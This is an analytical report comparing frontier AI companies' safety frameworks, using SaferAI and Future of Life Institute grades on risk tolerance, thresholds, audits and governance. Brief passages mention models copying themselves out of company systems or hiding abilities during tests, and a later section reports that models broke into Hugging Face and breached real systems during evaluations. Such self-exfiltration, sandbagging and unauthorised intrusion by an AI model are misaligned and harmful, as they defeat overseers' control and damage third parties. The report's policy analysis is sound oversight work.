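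The order was similar in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which came out that December. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a D-, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI an F. The three companies that got an F had no framework at the time.

### What the early graders agreed on

These groups used different methods, but those that looked closely at the first two frameworks found many of the same problems. The Federation of American Scientists did too, using nine criteria taken partly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. That choice of criteria should have favored the companies, so the federation's criticisms are more convincing than its praise.

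The graders agreed most on risk tolerance. The Federation of American Scientists found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had declared one, and SaferAI found the same for all six companies it rated.

Everyone who examined the capability thresholds wanted them to be more precise. OpenAI had a threshold for "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons and Anthropic had one for a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and both can reasonably be interpreted in different ways. The reviewers agreed less about how to fix this. SaferAI wanted companies to start estimating probabilities even if the first estimates were poor, while the Federation of American Scientists worried that quantifying too much too early would lead companies to follow outdated checklists instead of using their judgement.

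The graders approved of the commitment to specify safeguards in advance but doubted that the safeguards were strong enough. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic planned security that would probably stop criminals and make theft expensive for states. The Federation of American Scientists thought that a model this dangerous should be secure against states too. SaferAI wanted the same level of security for models that OpenAI rated "High". OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for autonomy included models that could copy themselves out of the company's systems despite the security in place. Once a model can do that, other safeguards may be useless, so the Federation of American Scientists argued that OpenAI shouldn't train or possess a model that comes close.

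Opinions on testing were more mixed. The Federation of American Scientists was impressed by how precisely Anthropic had described its tests for autonomy, but found its tests for misuse much less well defined. Anderson-Samways and colleagues and SaferAI valued forecasts because they help a company act in time.

Every grading that examined outside scrutiny found it weak. The Leverhulme reviewers found little sharing of information with governments, Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted earlier audits, and SaferAI wanted outsiders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership on these risks.

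Internal governance received the most favorable comments. The Federation of American Scientists praised OpenAI's chain of responsibility from a technical team up to the board, and Anthropic's decision to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Its main reservation was about the same emergency passage in which Anthropic mentioned consulting governments. The passage could undermine Anthropic's other commitments, because Anthropic itself would judge whether another developer was reckless enough to justify loosening the restrictions.

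## How do the frameworks score now, and what do they do well?

Graders in early 2024 had only two frameworks to compare. By the end of 2025 there were twelve, and Stelling and colleagues graded them all in the SaferAI assessment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four dimensions.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
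|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
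| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

For the five best-known companies, the graders read Anthropic's version 2.2 (May 2025), OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025), Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September 2025), Meta's first framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). All except OpenAI have since replaced their main text, so Anthropic's 34%, for example, doesn't cover version 3. The scores here date from March 2026. SaferAI has kept updating its ranking, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, so its latest figures may differ.

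### Where the top five get their points

About two thirds of Anthropic's points come from risk treatment and risk governance. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or deploy models, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic scored 75% for each, and the Trust alone adds almost two points to the total. It scored 90% for how it treats staff who raise concerns. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from talking publicly about safety. Anthropic scored much lower on identifying risks and on stating how much risk it would accept.

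OpenAI's scores are more even, and it leads in the two dimensions where Anthropic is weak. It divides the risk of losing control of a model into research categories, such as a model that copies itself or hides its abilities during tests. For safeguards against misuse, it sets three targets: the model should resist attempts to bypass its filters, the company should detect harmful use, and only vetted users should have access to the riskiest abilities. OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group and 90% for a board committee, because the board can reverse management's decisions.

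Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and a single criterion is enough to explain the gap. OpenAI got 0% for how often it promises to evaluate its models, while Anthropic got 100%. This criterion makes up 1.25% of the total score, so OpenAI would have come first if it had copied Anthropic's schedule. Both companies could also raise their scores by copying each other on other criteria. With SaferAI's weights, a framework that took the better of their two scores on every criterion would get about 43%, nine points more than Anthropic's.

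G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, came third mainly because of its governance. Its Frontier AI Governance Board includes the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Stelling and colleagues gave the board 90% as a management-level risk committee, and no other company got more than 25% on that criterion. G42 also got 90% for promising annual external audits. Without the 3.7 points from these two provisions, G42 would be roughly level with Google DeepMind.

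Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework, which complicates G42's result. I don't think this shows that they marked G42 generously, but a company that gets advice from its future grader probably knows better what the grader is looking for.

Meta's strength is threat modelling. Its 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent, describes a scenario for each, and lists the abilities that would make the scenario possible. In one outcome, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. In the scenario for this outcome, an attacker uses the model to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets far more cheaply than by hiring criminals. One of the abilities listed is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of any company, which contributed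 about four of the 21 points in its total score. It scored only 15% for governance, partly because the framework describes no oversight by the board.

Google DeepMind was the only company to include all four of the main risk areas that the graders looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also ties its capability thresholds to security levels from the think tank RAND, which describe how capable an attacker a developer should be able to withstand. These levels are more specific than a promise of "strong" security, and Google DeepMind explains why theft of a model at each threshold would be dangerous. It lost the most marks on governance, where it scored 12%. It mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without saying what they are.

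### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel graded newer material. By its cut-off date in June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all replaced the texts that SaferAI graded. OpenAI still had the same main text, plus its new Frontier Governance Framework. The panel gave these grades for safety frameworks:

| Company | Grade | Panel's main reasons |
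|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | The most detailed thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling; a Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviews |
| OpenAI | C+ | Close to Anthropic in quality, but leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Sound use of RAND's security levels, but no clear decision-maker and no audits |
| Meta | C- | Strong threat modelling, but inadequate on chemical and biological risks, with undisclosed thresholds |
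| xAI | D | Some useful threat modelling and thresholds, but no defined decision-maker or oversight body |
| Z.ai | D- | No framework, but a dedicated safety team |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No framework, but a dedicated safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework |
| Mistral AI | F | No framework |

The panel and SaferAI credited many of the same things, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Meta's threat modelling and Google DeepMind's security levels, though some of this agreement may reflect the evidence they shared. They disagreed on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranked higher.

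Anthropic kept the top grade, a B-, because its framework is detailed, even though the panel strongly disliked one of its changes. Version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, and one reviewer thought this had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. Reviewers made similar complaints about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Companies without a framework got a little credit for signing general safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference".

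No company got a lower letter grade for its framework than for its safety work overall. Anthropic, for example, got a B- for its framework and a C+ overall, and xAI got a D and an F. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, was a D+. This could mean companies are somewhat better at writing policies than at doing the work the policies cover. But the panel used different evidence in each domain, and a B- may be harder to earn in one than in another.

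### What most companies do reasonably well

The frameworks have few strengths in common. There are only eight criteria, out of SaferAI's 65, on which at least half of the twelve companies scored 50% or more, and even a score of 50% means that important gaps remain.

| Criterion | Companies with 50% or more | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Sets rules for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model | 10 | 75% (six companies) |
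| Reports its risks to the public | 9 | 75% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI) |
| Sets a security target for each capability threshold | 7 | 90% (G42) |
| Describes its governance structure | 7 | 90% (Microsoft) |
| Sets a target for misuse safeguards at each threshold | 6 | 75% (OpenAI) |
| Defines its security measures precisely | 6 | 90% (Amazon) |
| Tests models as thoroughly as an attacker would | 6 | 90% (OpenAI) |
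| Shares evaluation results | 6 | 90% (Anthropic) |

The rules for development and deployment decisions are the clearest success. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each got 75% because they explain who decides and on what basis. At Amazon, for example, the team that tests a model must report any result above a threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver got 50%, and only xAI and Cohere did badly, with 10% each.

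A procedure can be clear without being strict. OpenAI got 75% even though it makes its leadership responsible for the final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. I'd treat this criterion as a test of whether an outsider can tell who is responsible, which is useful to know when something goes wrong. Enforceability covers whether the rules would stop a dangerous deployment, and the frameworks do much worse on it.

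Meta and OpenAI each scored much better on one part of security than the other. Targets describe how secure the model must be, and measures are what the company does to get there. Meta got 75% for its targets but 10% for its measures, so a reader of its framework would know what level of security to expect but not how Meta would achieve it. OpenAI got 10% for its targets and 50% for its measures, since it describes many precautions without stating what level of protection would be enough.

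The companies' scores for testing varied widely. OpenAI got 90% for describing several ways to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic and Microsoft got 75%, partly because they recognise that testers should match the resources of a realistic attacker. xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere got 0%. These scores matter because even a well-chosen threshold is of limited use if a company's tests miss the ability it covers.

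Half of the companies also have decent commitments to share what they find. Anthropic promises to give the public and its staff summaries of its evaluations, and it shares results with the government, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each risk category and its reasons for major deployments. Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's abilities, limitations and risk level. Google DeepMind got 50% for aiming to inform governments about sufficiently dangerous models, though it doesn't commit to publishing evaluation results.

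The leading companies define their capability thresholds better than the others do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored 50% for describing theirs in words, and no company scored higher. Meta and OpenAI both use several tiers, so that a more dangerous model triggers a stronger response. A few thresholds contain numbers. One of OpenAI's, for AI that speeds up AI research, is reached when progress equivalent to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the company sustains that pace for several months. An outsider could argue about whether OpenAI had reached this threshold, which is harder with one that depends on "meaningful" help to an attacker. But OpenAI is unusual in setting a threshold this specific, and no company scored more than 25% for quantitative thresholds.

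### What single companies do best

Anthropic's evaluation schedule earned the assessment's only perfect score because Anthropic tests again whenever a fixed time has passed or the computing power used for training has increased by a certain amount.

Naver came close with 90%, for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft, which re-evaluates its models at least every six months, got 75%. Scores drop quickly after these three, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less on this criterion. METR nevertheless lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a common element of companies' policies. A company can address timing by saying it will test "regularly", without committing to a schedule.

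Amazon has the most detailed security section, which runs to nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards and the service that manages the encryption keys. For some critical components, Amazon also uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. Stelling and colleagues think other companies could use such methods to show in advance that their security is good enough. Amazon's large cloud business probably gave it a head start here. Amazon still scored only 23% overall for risk treatment, because it says very little about checking whether its safeguards keep working.

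xAI is even more lopsided. It published a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and it named outside organisations that helped develop it. Stelling and colleagues consider this the leading example of a published risk model. Yet xAI got 0% for its security measures because it said only that it had implemented appropriate standards. It had thought carefully about one route to disaster and told readers almost nothing about how it would prevent the theft of a model that could help someone take it.

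NVIDIA did best on safety culture. It describes regular safety drills and interviews with its engineers to find early signs of new risks, and got 75% for both its culture and its incident response plans. Microsoft got 75% for naming senior executives as the owners of particular risks, meaning the people who have to answer for them. Seven companies got 10% or less on this measure. The provision is easy to copy, and I'm surprised so few companies have done so.

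### The gap between the median and the peer ceiling

A framework with every company's best provisions would score 54%, three times the median. The difference is much larger in some dimensions than in others.

| Dimension | Median | Highest score of any company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% | 33 points |
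| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps reflect two different problems. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades. A typical AI company could fix much of its governance by adopting the same arrangements. Some companies have, but most haven't written them into their frameworks. Even the best companies score low in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk from a frontier model well enough, or how to show that a given safeguard reduces it to an acceptable level. If so, better risk analysis will require new research.

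The scores within risk treatment offer some support for this. The ceiling is 74% for security against theft, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse and 38% for evidence that the model itself won't act harmfully. Companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity to prevent theft, but have much less to borrow for the other two.

I find the explanation less convincing for risk tolerance, which is part of risk analysis. Other industries have long stated numerical tolerances, so an AI company could write one down today, even if it couldn't yet measure whether its models stayed within it. The ceiling for setting a risk tolerance is still only 23%, which looks at least partly like the companies' choice.

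The ceiling for governance may also be high partly because governance is easy to describe. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a company has promised a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company can score well by describing a committee that turns out to be weak. This is harder in risk analysis, where a high score requires a number or an argument that others can check.

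Experience with corporate governance doesn't seem to be enough either. Microsoft and Amazon, both large, established companies, scored 25% and 21% on governance, well below Anthropic's 49%. Stelling and colleagues offer three possible explanations: frontier AI may need different governance, the companies may have left existing practices out of their frameworks, or they may face less pressure to be specific because their models are less capable. The second explanation seems plausible for Microsoft, which refers to existing internal audits and channels for reporting concerns but gives few details about how they apply to AI.

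### What the leaders could learn from smaller developers

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the "frontier five", Stelling and colleagues' name for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Eight of these criteria are about governance, four about risk identification, three about risk treatment and one about risk analysis. The best scores include those for G42's risk committee, Amazon's security measures, NVIDIA's safety drills and Microsoft's risk owners.

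Not all of these leads mean much. On four of the criteria, the best score is only 10% or 25%.

Even where the lead is real, it may mean that the leading developers have something to learn from the others. It may also mean that a company far from building a dangerous model finds it easy to promise strict safeguards, because it doesn't expect to have to apply them soon. Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, so they can't tell which is right, and they suggest comparing strong commitments with what companies actually do.

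The second possibility would weaken the case for the peer ceiling only slightly. The ceiling falls from 54% to about 48% if it is recalculated with only the frontier five, and to about 52% if only G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, is left out. So the leading developers could raise their scores most of the way to the ceiling by copying one another, and they can't dismiss those provisions as promises from companies with little at stake.

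## Why do they score low on risk tolerance and on new kinds of risk?

A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would still score only 23% on risk tolerance, because no company has stated what probability of a catastrophe it would accept. The companies do even worse at looking for risks that nobody has listed yet, and most propose little to guard against loss of control.

### What full marks would take

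One example of the risk tolerance Stelling and colleagues want is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. This specifies a severity, a probability and a period. A company would need a tolerance for every risk it covers, although it could use the same one for all of them. It might also need more than one limit for each risk, since it could stay within this one while running almost a 1% chance a year of a $500 billion disaster.

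Three equally weighted criteria make up 80% of the score. To meet them, a company has to describe its tolerance at least in words, attach probabilities to the scenarios it describes, and express both severity and probability in numbers. SaferAI's example would satisfy all three. The other 20% is for process, which covers whether the company consults the public or regulators and whether it justifies accepting more risk than other industries do.

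A company that described its risk tolerance perfectly in words and did nothing else would score 26%. The low scores therefore result partly from the rubric, and they reflect a lack of stated probabilities more than a failure to think about harm.

| Company | Score for risk tolerance | Wording in the graded framework | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | A list of "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as "widespread economic damage" through fraud and scams | A size for "widespread"; a probability |
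| OpenAI | 16% | Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | A probability |
| xAI | 13% | Over 100 people killed, or damage above $1 billion, through cyberterrorism or weapons of mass destruction | A probability; any tolerance for loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | Thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of severe harm; a probability; any tolerance for misaligned models |

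Magic scored 9%; Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 7%; and NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere each scored 3%. In typical wording, Anthropic promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and Meta aims in its *Frontier AI Framework* to keep them "within tolerable levels". An outsider can't show that a company has broken such a promise, because the company decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI has a similar problem with its safeguards, which should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what this means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on the forum LessWrong still found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

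xAI's score looks slightly too low. OpenAI and Magic each got 10% on the second criterion for putting rough numbers on severe harm, while xAI got 0% despite giving more precise ones. With the same 10%, xAI would have tied with OpenAI at 16%.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the same gap in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, and none had a plan for estimating that risk. The review used earlier versions of the frameworks than SaferAI did for every company except Meta, so the other four revised their frameworks without closing the gap.

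### What depends on the missing number

In theory, a company first decides how much risk it will accept. It works out how capable a model would have to be for its risk to exceed that limit, and sets a capability threshold there or a little below. Then it chooses safeguards that keep the remaining risk under the limit.

Suppose a company estimates that a model at its threshold for cyberattacks would, without safeguards, create a 5% chance per year of a disaster costing more than $500 million. Its safeguards cut that risk by 90%, to 0.5%. The company can release the model if its tolerance is 1%, the example SaferAI uses, but needs better safeguards if its tolerance is 0.1%. If it hasn't set a tolerance, nobody can tell whether 0.5% is good enough, even if all the estimates are right.

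Most companies haven't published the other numbers in this calculation either.

| What the graders looked for | Best score | Companies with 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for key risk indicators | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) | 8 |
| Numerical targets for security against theft | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 11 |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 12 |
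| Any targets for evidence that the model itself is safe | 50% (OpenAI) | 9 |
| Reasons why each threshold and its safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 6 |

No company has set a numerical target for its misuse safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeeding. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from an ASL-3 model, but it didn't define "highly unlikely".

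Google DeepMind did best at justifying its pairs of thresholds and safeguards, despite having one of the vaguest risk tolerances. It argues, for example, that someone who stole a model that speeds up AI research could use it to build even more dangerous models. That is a good reason to improve security, but it doesn't show that the recommended level is enough.

Capability thresholds are a substitute for limits on risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls them current best practice, but adds that companies could also define thresholds by likelihood or severity, an approach researchers are still developing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects that a capability threshold often leaves out the circumstances in which people use a model. The same ability becomes more dangerous if, for instance, more attackers learn to exploit it. Only Google DeepMind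 and Meta scored above 10% for monitoring such outside changes. (Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the SaferAI assessment.)

### Risk compared with competitors

Stelling and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The clauses work differently, but they all partly replace an absolute limit on risk with a relative one.

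Meta built the comparison into its threshold, which a model reaches only if it "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". A model that gives attackers another way to do what they can already do wouldn't count. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added its clause comparing its models with widely available ones.

In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause that lets the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices.

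If one company weakens its safeguards, every company that compares itself with that one could weaken its own. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without anyone noticing. For example, if companies take turns releasing models and each accepts 10% more risk than the last one did, the risk is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although no single increase looks large.

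Companies also use different baselines. Some compare a model with what people can do without it, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Such a comparison seems more defensible when the baseline is a train system with a long safety record than when it is a competitor's model that came out a few months ago.

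According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a valid concern, and holding back a model also does little good if an equally capable one is available without safeguards.

But the reply is about what a company should do under competition and doesn't settle how dangerous its model is. A company could state an absolute tolerance and add that it may exceed that limit if a competitor already has. Outsiders would then know when the company had gone over its limit and by how much. Anthropic's clause came closest to this because it included a promise to acknowledge the overall risk.

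### Risks that nobody has listed

SaferAI looks for a dedicated process for finding unknown risks before release, because a risk tolerance set for biological weapons doesn't cover a danger the company hasn't thought of. It expects the company to explain how much time and access its testers get and what expertise they need, and to have outsiders search as well. The search should also cover new routes to known harms. For instance, a model that can take in much longer prompts may be able to learn tasks it previously couldn't.

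Amazon scored 10% for searching for new kinds of risk, G42 and NVIDIA 7%, and the other nine companies 0%. OpenAI had planned such a search in its 2023 framework, which included a workstream for adding new categories of risk and conceded that the existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI had praised that plan, but gave version 2 of the framework 0%.

Meta scores higher, at 63%, on monitoring for new risks after release. It plans periodic workshops with experts and promises to design new tests for the threats they identify. However, a new risk affects the rest of Meta's process only if a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so Meta might overlook a model that makes most of an attack much easier.

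Collman and colleagues compare managing AI risk to crossing a minefield. A company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for the ones it can't detect yet. They found that the frameworks largely lack the last part. The petroleum industry, by contrast, has procedures for documenting previously unknown risks after accidents and near misses.

Companies also leave out known risks that they don't understand well. In the version Collman and colleagues read, Anthropic excluded highly persuasive models from its commitments because it didn't yet understand them well enough. Cohere excluded models that act autonomously or copy themselves, arguing that research on how likely and harmful they are is still immature. Collman and colleagues would accept an exclusion if the company had good evidence that the risk was below some stated percentage. Poor understanding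 should make a company's estimate of a risk more uncertain, but leaving the risk out affects its commitments the same way as estimating the risk at zero.

### Little to prevent loss of control

For measures against loss of control, OpenAI scored 30%, Google DeepMind 22% and Anthropic 14%. The other nine companies got 10% or less, and the median was 6%, the lowest for any kind of safeguard.

The leading companies mostly describe research they still have to do. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches". Anthropic promises "an affirmative case" that a sufficiently advanced model is safe, without explaining how it would make one. OpenAI lists conditions that would be reassuring, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but doesn't turn them into measurable targets.

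A company can score well on planning without having solved an open research problem, if it states at what level of ability it will need evidence about a model's own behaviour, why it expects to have that evidence in time, and which technical milestones it must reach first. No company scored above 25% for this. Companies are also graded on whether they name the assumptions they rely on, such as that a model isn't secretly underperforming on tests. Only Google DeepMind scored above 25% there.

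Events in 2026 made this gap more serious. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It now requires a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. A company can commit to such a measure in advance, even if nobody can yet prove that a model is trustworthy.

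### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The best defence for leaving out the numbers is that nobody knows how to estimate them yet. Cohere makes a version of this argument when it says the research is immature, and Meta hopes its framework will encourage work on quantifying risks.

Ziosi and colleagues give this defence some support. There is no relevant historical data on loss of control, and one risk may arise through many interacting scenarios. A single number can hide this uncertainty, especially when people use it to compare very different risks.

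However, a company can set a risk tolerance before it can measure the risk, just as a town can set a speed limit before it buys a radar gun. The drawback is that a company can easily promise to stay within a limit that nobody can measure. It could write "one in a billion" into its framework, earn points from SaferAI and carry on as before.

Other industries have both risk limits and ways to estimate whether they meet them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

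A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can check the aviation figure by watching one plane. Engineers have to build such estimates from smaller ones. In nuclear power, they trace an accident back to its possible causes and follow each initial fault forward to its possible outcomes. AI companies can break a scenario into steps in the same way, but they have much less data on how often each step succeeds, and human attackers, unlike valves and pumps, adapt to safeguards.

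AI models may also be able to subvert their own assessment, which Collman and colleagues regard as a reason to expect more of AI companies than of other industries. They argue that a company should publish a number even if it's a guess, and revise it as understanding improves. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They also suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because the results would look unacceptable. Real uncertainty could also explain the missing numbers, and Collman and colleagues start from the view that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster.

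As a compromise, SaferAI's rubric lets a company describe a scenario in words and set an upper limit on its probability, without putting a figure on the damage. Meta already has the scenarios. If it added a convincing probability limit to each, its score for risk tolerance could rise from 22% to about 46%.

Researchers have started to produce the estimates that such limits would require. In one method that Ziosi and colleagues describe, researchers break an attack into steps, estimate how often each would succeed without AI, use test results to estimate how much a model helps, and combine these estimates. They have applied it to nine cybersecurity scenarios. The companies' argument is therefore weaker for cyberattacks, where there are past attacks to learn from, than for loss of control.

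### Risk tolerance in the 2026 documents

Some of the newer documents are more specific about severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These figures are far lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's main framework. But the newer framework uses the word "material" where SaferAI would want a probability, and a company and its critics can easily disagree about what "material" means.

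Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still starts from catastrophic outcomes and now defines them for loss of control too. This means Meta can set a limit for a defined scenario in the area where companies have the weakest safeguards.

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in August 2026 still depended on a capability threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. When OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule this out, readers learned what Astra might be able to do, but the threshold didn't include how likely it was to cause a disaster. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is now rewriting its main framework.

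The European Code of Practice pushes companies towards clearer limits. Signatories have to set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. The margin should allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss abilities, and safeguards that people get around. But the Code lets companies express their risk estimates either as percentages and euros or in words such as "moderate" and "unlikely". If a company chooses words, the EU's AI Office will find it hard to check the safety margin, because nobody can measure how far a model's risk is below "moderate".

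## Why do they score low on outside scrutiny?

If a company calls its risk "moderate", readers have to trust its judgement unless someone independent can look at the evidence. Outsiders could check whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company does follow it, and whether particular tests and safeguards work. A company can pass one check and fail another, for example by faithfully following a framework whose thresholds are far too high.

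Nine of SaferAI's criteria cover these checks.

| What outsiders would do | What they would be checking | Best score | Companies with 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the company's risk models | Soundness | 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI) | 6 |
| Audit the company | All three | 90% (G42) | 7 |
| Review how it tests models | Tests | 25% (G42, Magic) | 10 |
| Repeat its tests of models | Tests | 50% (Anthropic) | 9 |
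| Verify its security against theft | Safeguards | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 10 |
| Verify its safeguards against misuse | Safeguards | 25% (OpenAI, G42) | 10 |
| Review how it monitors its safeguards | Safeguards | 50% (OpenAI) | 9 |
| Repeat its tests of safeguards | Safeguards | 50% (Anthropic) | 10 |
| Report their findings without interference | Tests and safeguards | 0% | 12 |

The two criteria on verifying security and misuse safeguards count only if a company scores higher on them than it usually does in that area. The other seven make up about 9% of the total score. With SaferAI's weights, the median company earns about 9% of the points available for those seven, half the median for frameworks as a whole. Anthropic gets 48% and G42 gets 43%, both higher than their overall scores. OpenAI gets 34%, about the same as its overall score.

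### What the audit scores measure

External auditing has the most weight of the nine criteria, at 2.5% of the total. To get full marks, a company would need outside experts to review its risks, its safeguards and whether it follows its framework, ideally with full independence and enough access. G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI and Amazon 50%, and Cohere 25%. Six companies scored 10% and NVIDIA scored 0%.

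Because this criterion combines all three checks, companies earned points for different promises. G42 and Anthropic promised yearly reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. OpenAI requires outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but not to check whether it follows its framework. Amazon hires specialist firms and academics to test its models by attacking them, but doesn't say how independent these testers are. OpenAI and Amazon both scored 50%, but that score doesn't show that outsiders check whether a company follows its framework.

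G42's 15-point lead over Anthropic may also overstate the difference between them. G42 promises audits to "verify compliance with the Framework", which needn't include judging whether its safeguards work. Anthropic explicitly excluded that judgement from its own review, and its lower score may partly reflect this openness.

The Future of Life Institute also credits Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. It recommends that Google DeepMind set up an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its framework.

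### What a clean audit of Anthropic would show

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer would assess Anthropic's compliance with the policy's main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes".

When Anthropic wants to release a new model under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write a report on what the model can do and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also asks experts inside and outside the company for feedback. If the two executives decide to go ahead, they share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. A reviewer can look for each document, compare the dates and interview the people involved. If everything is in order, the reviewer reports no problems.

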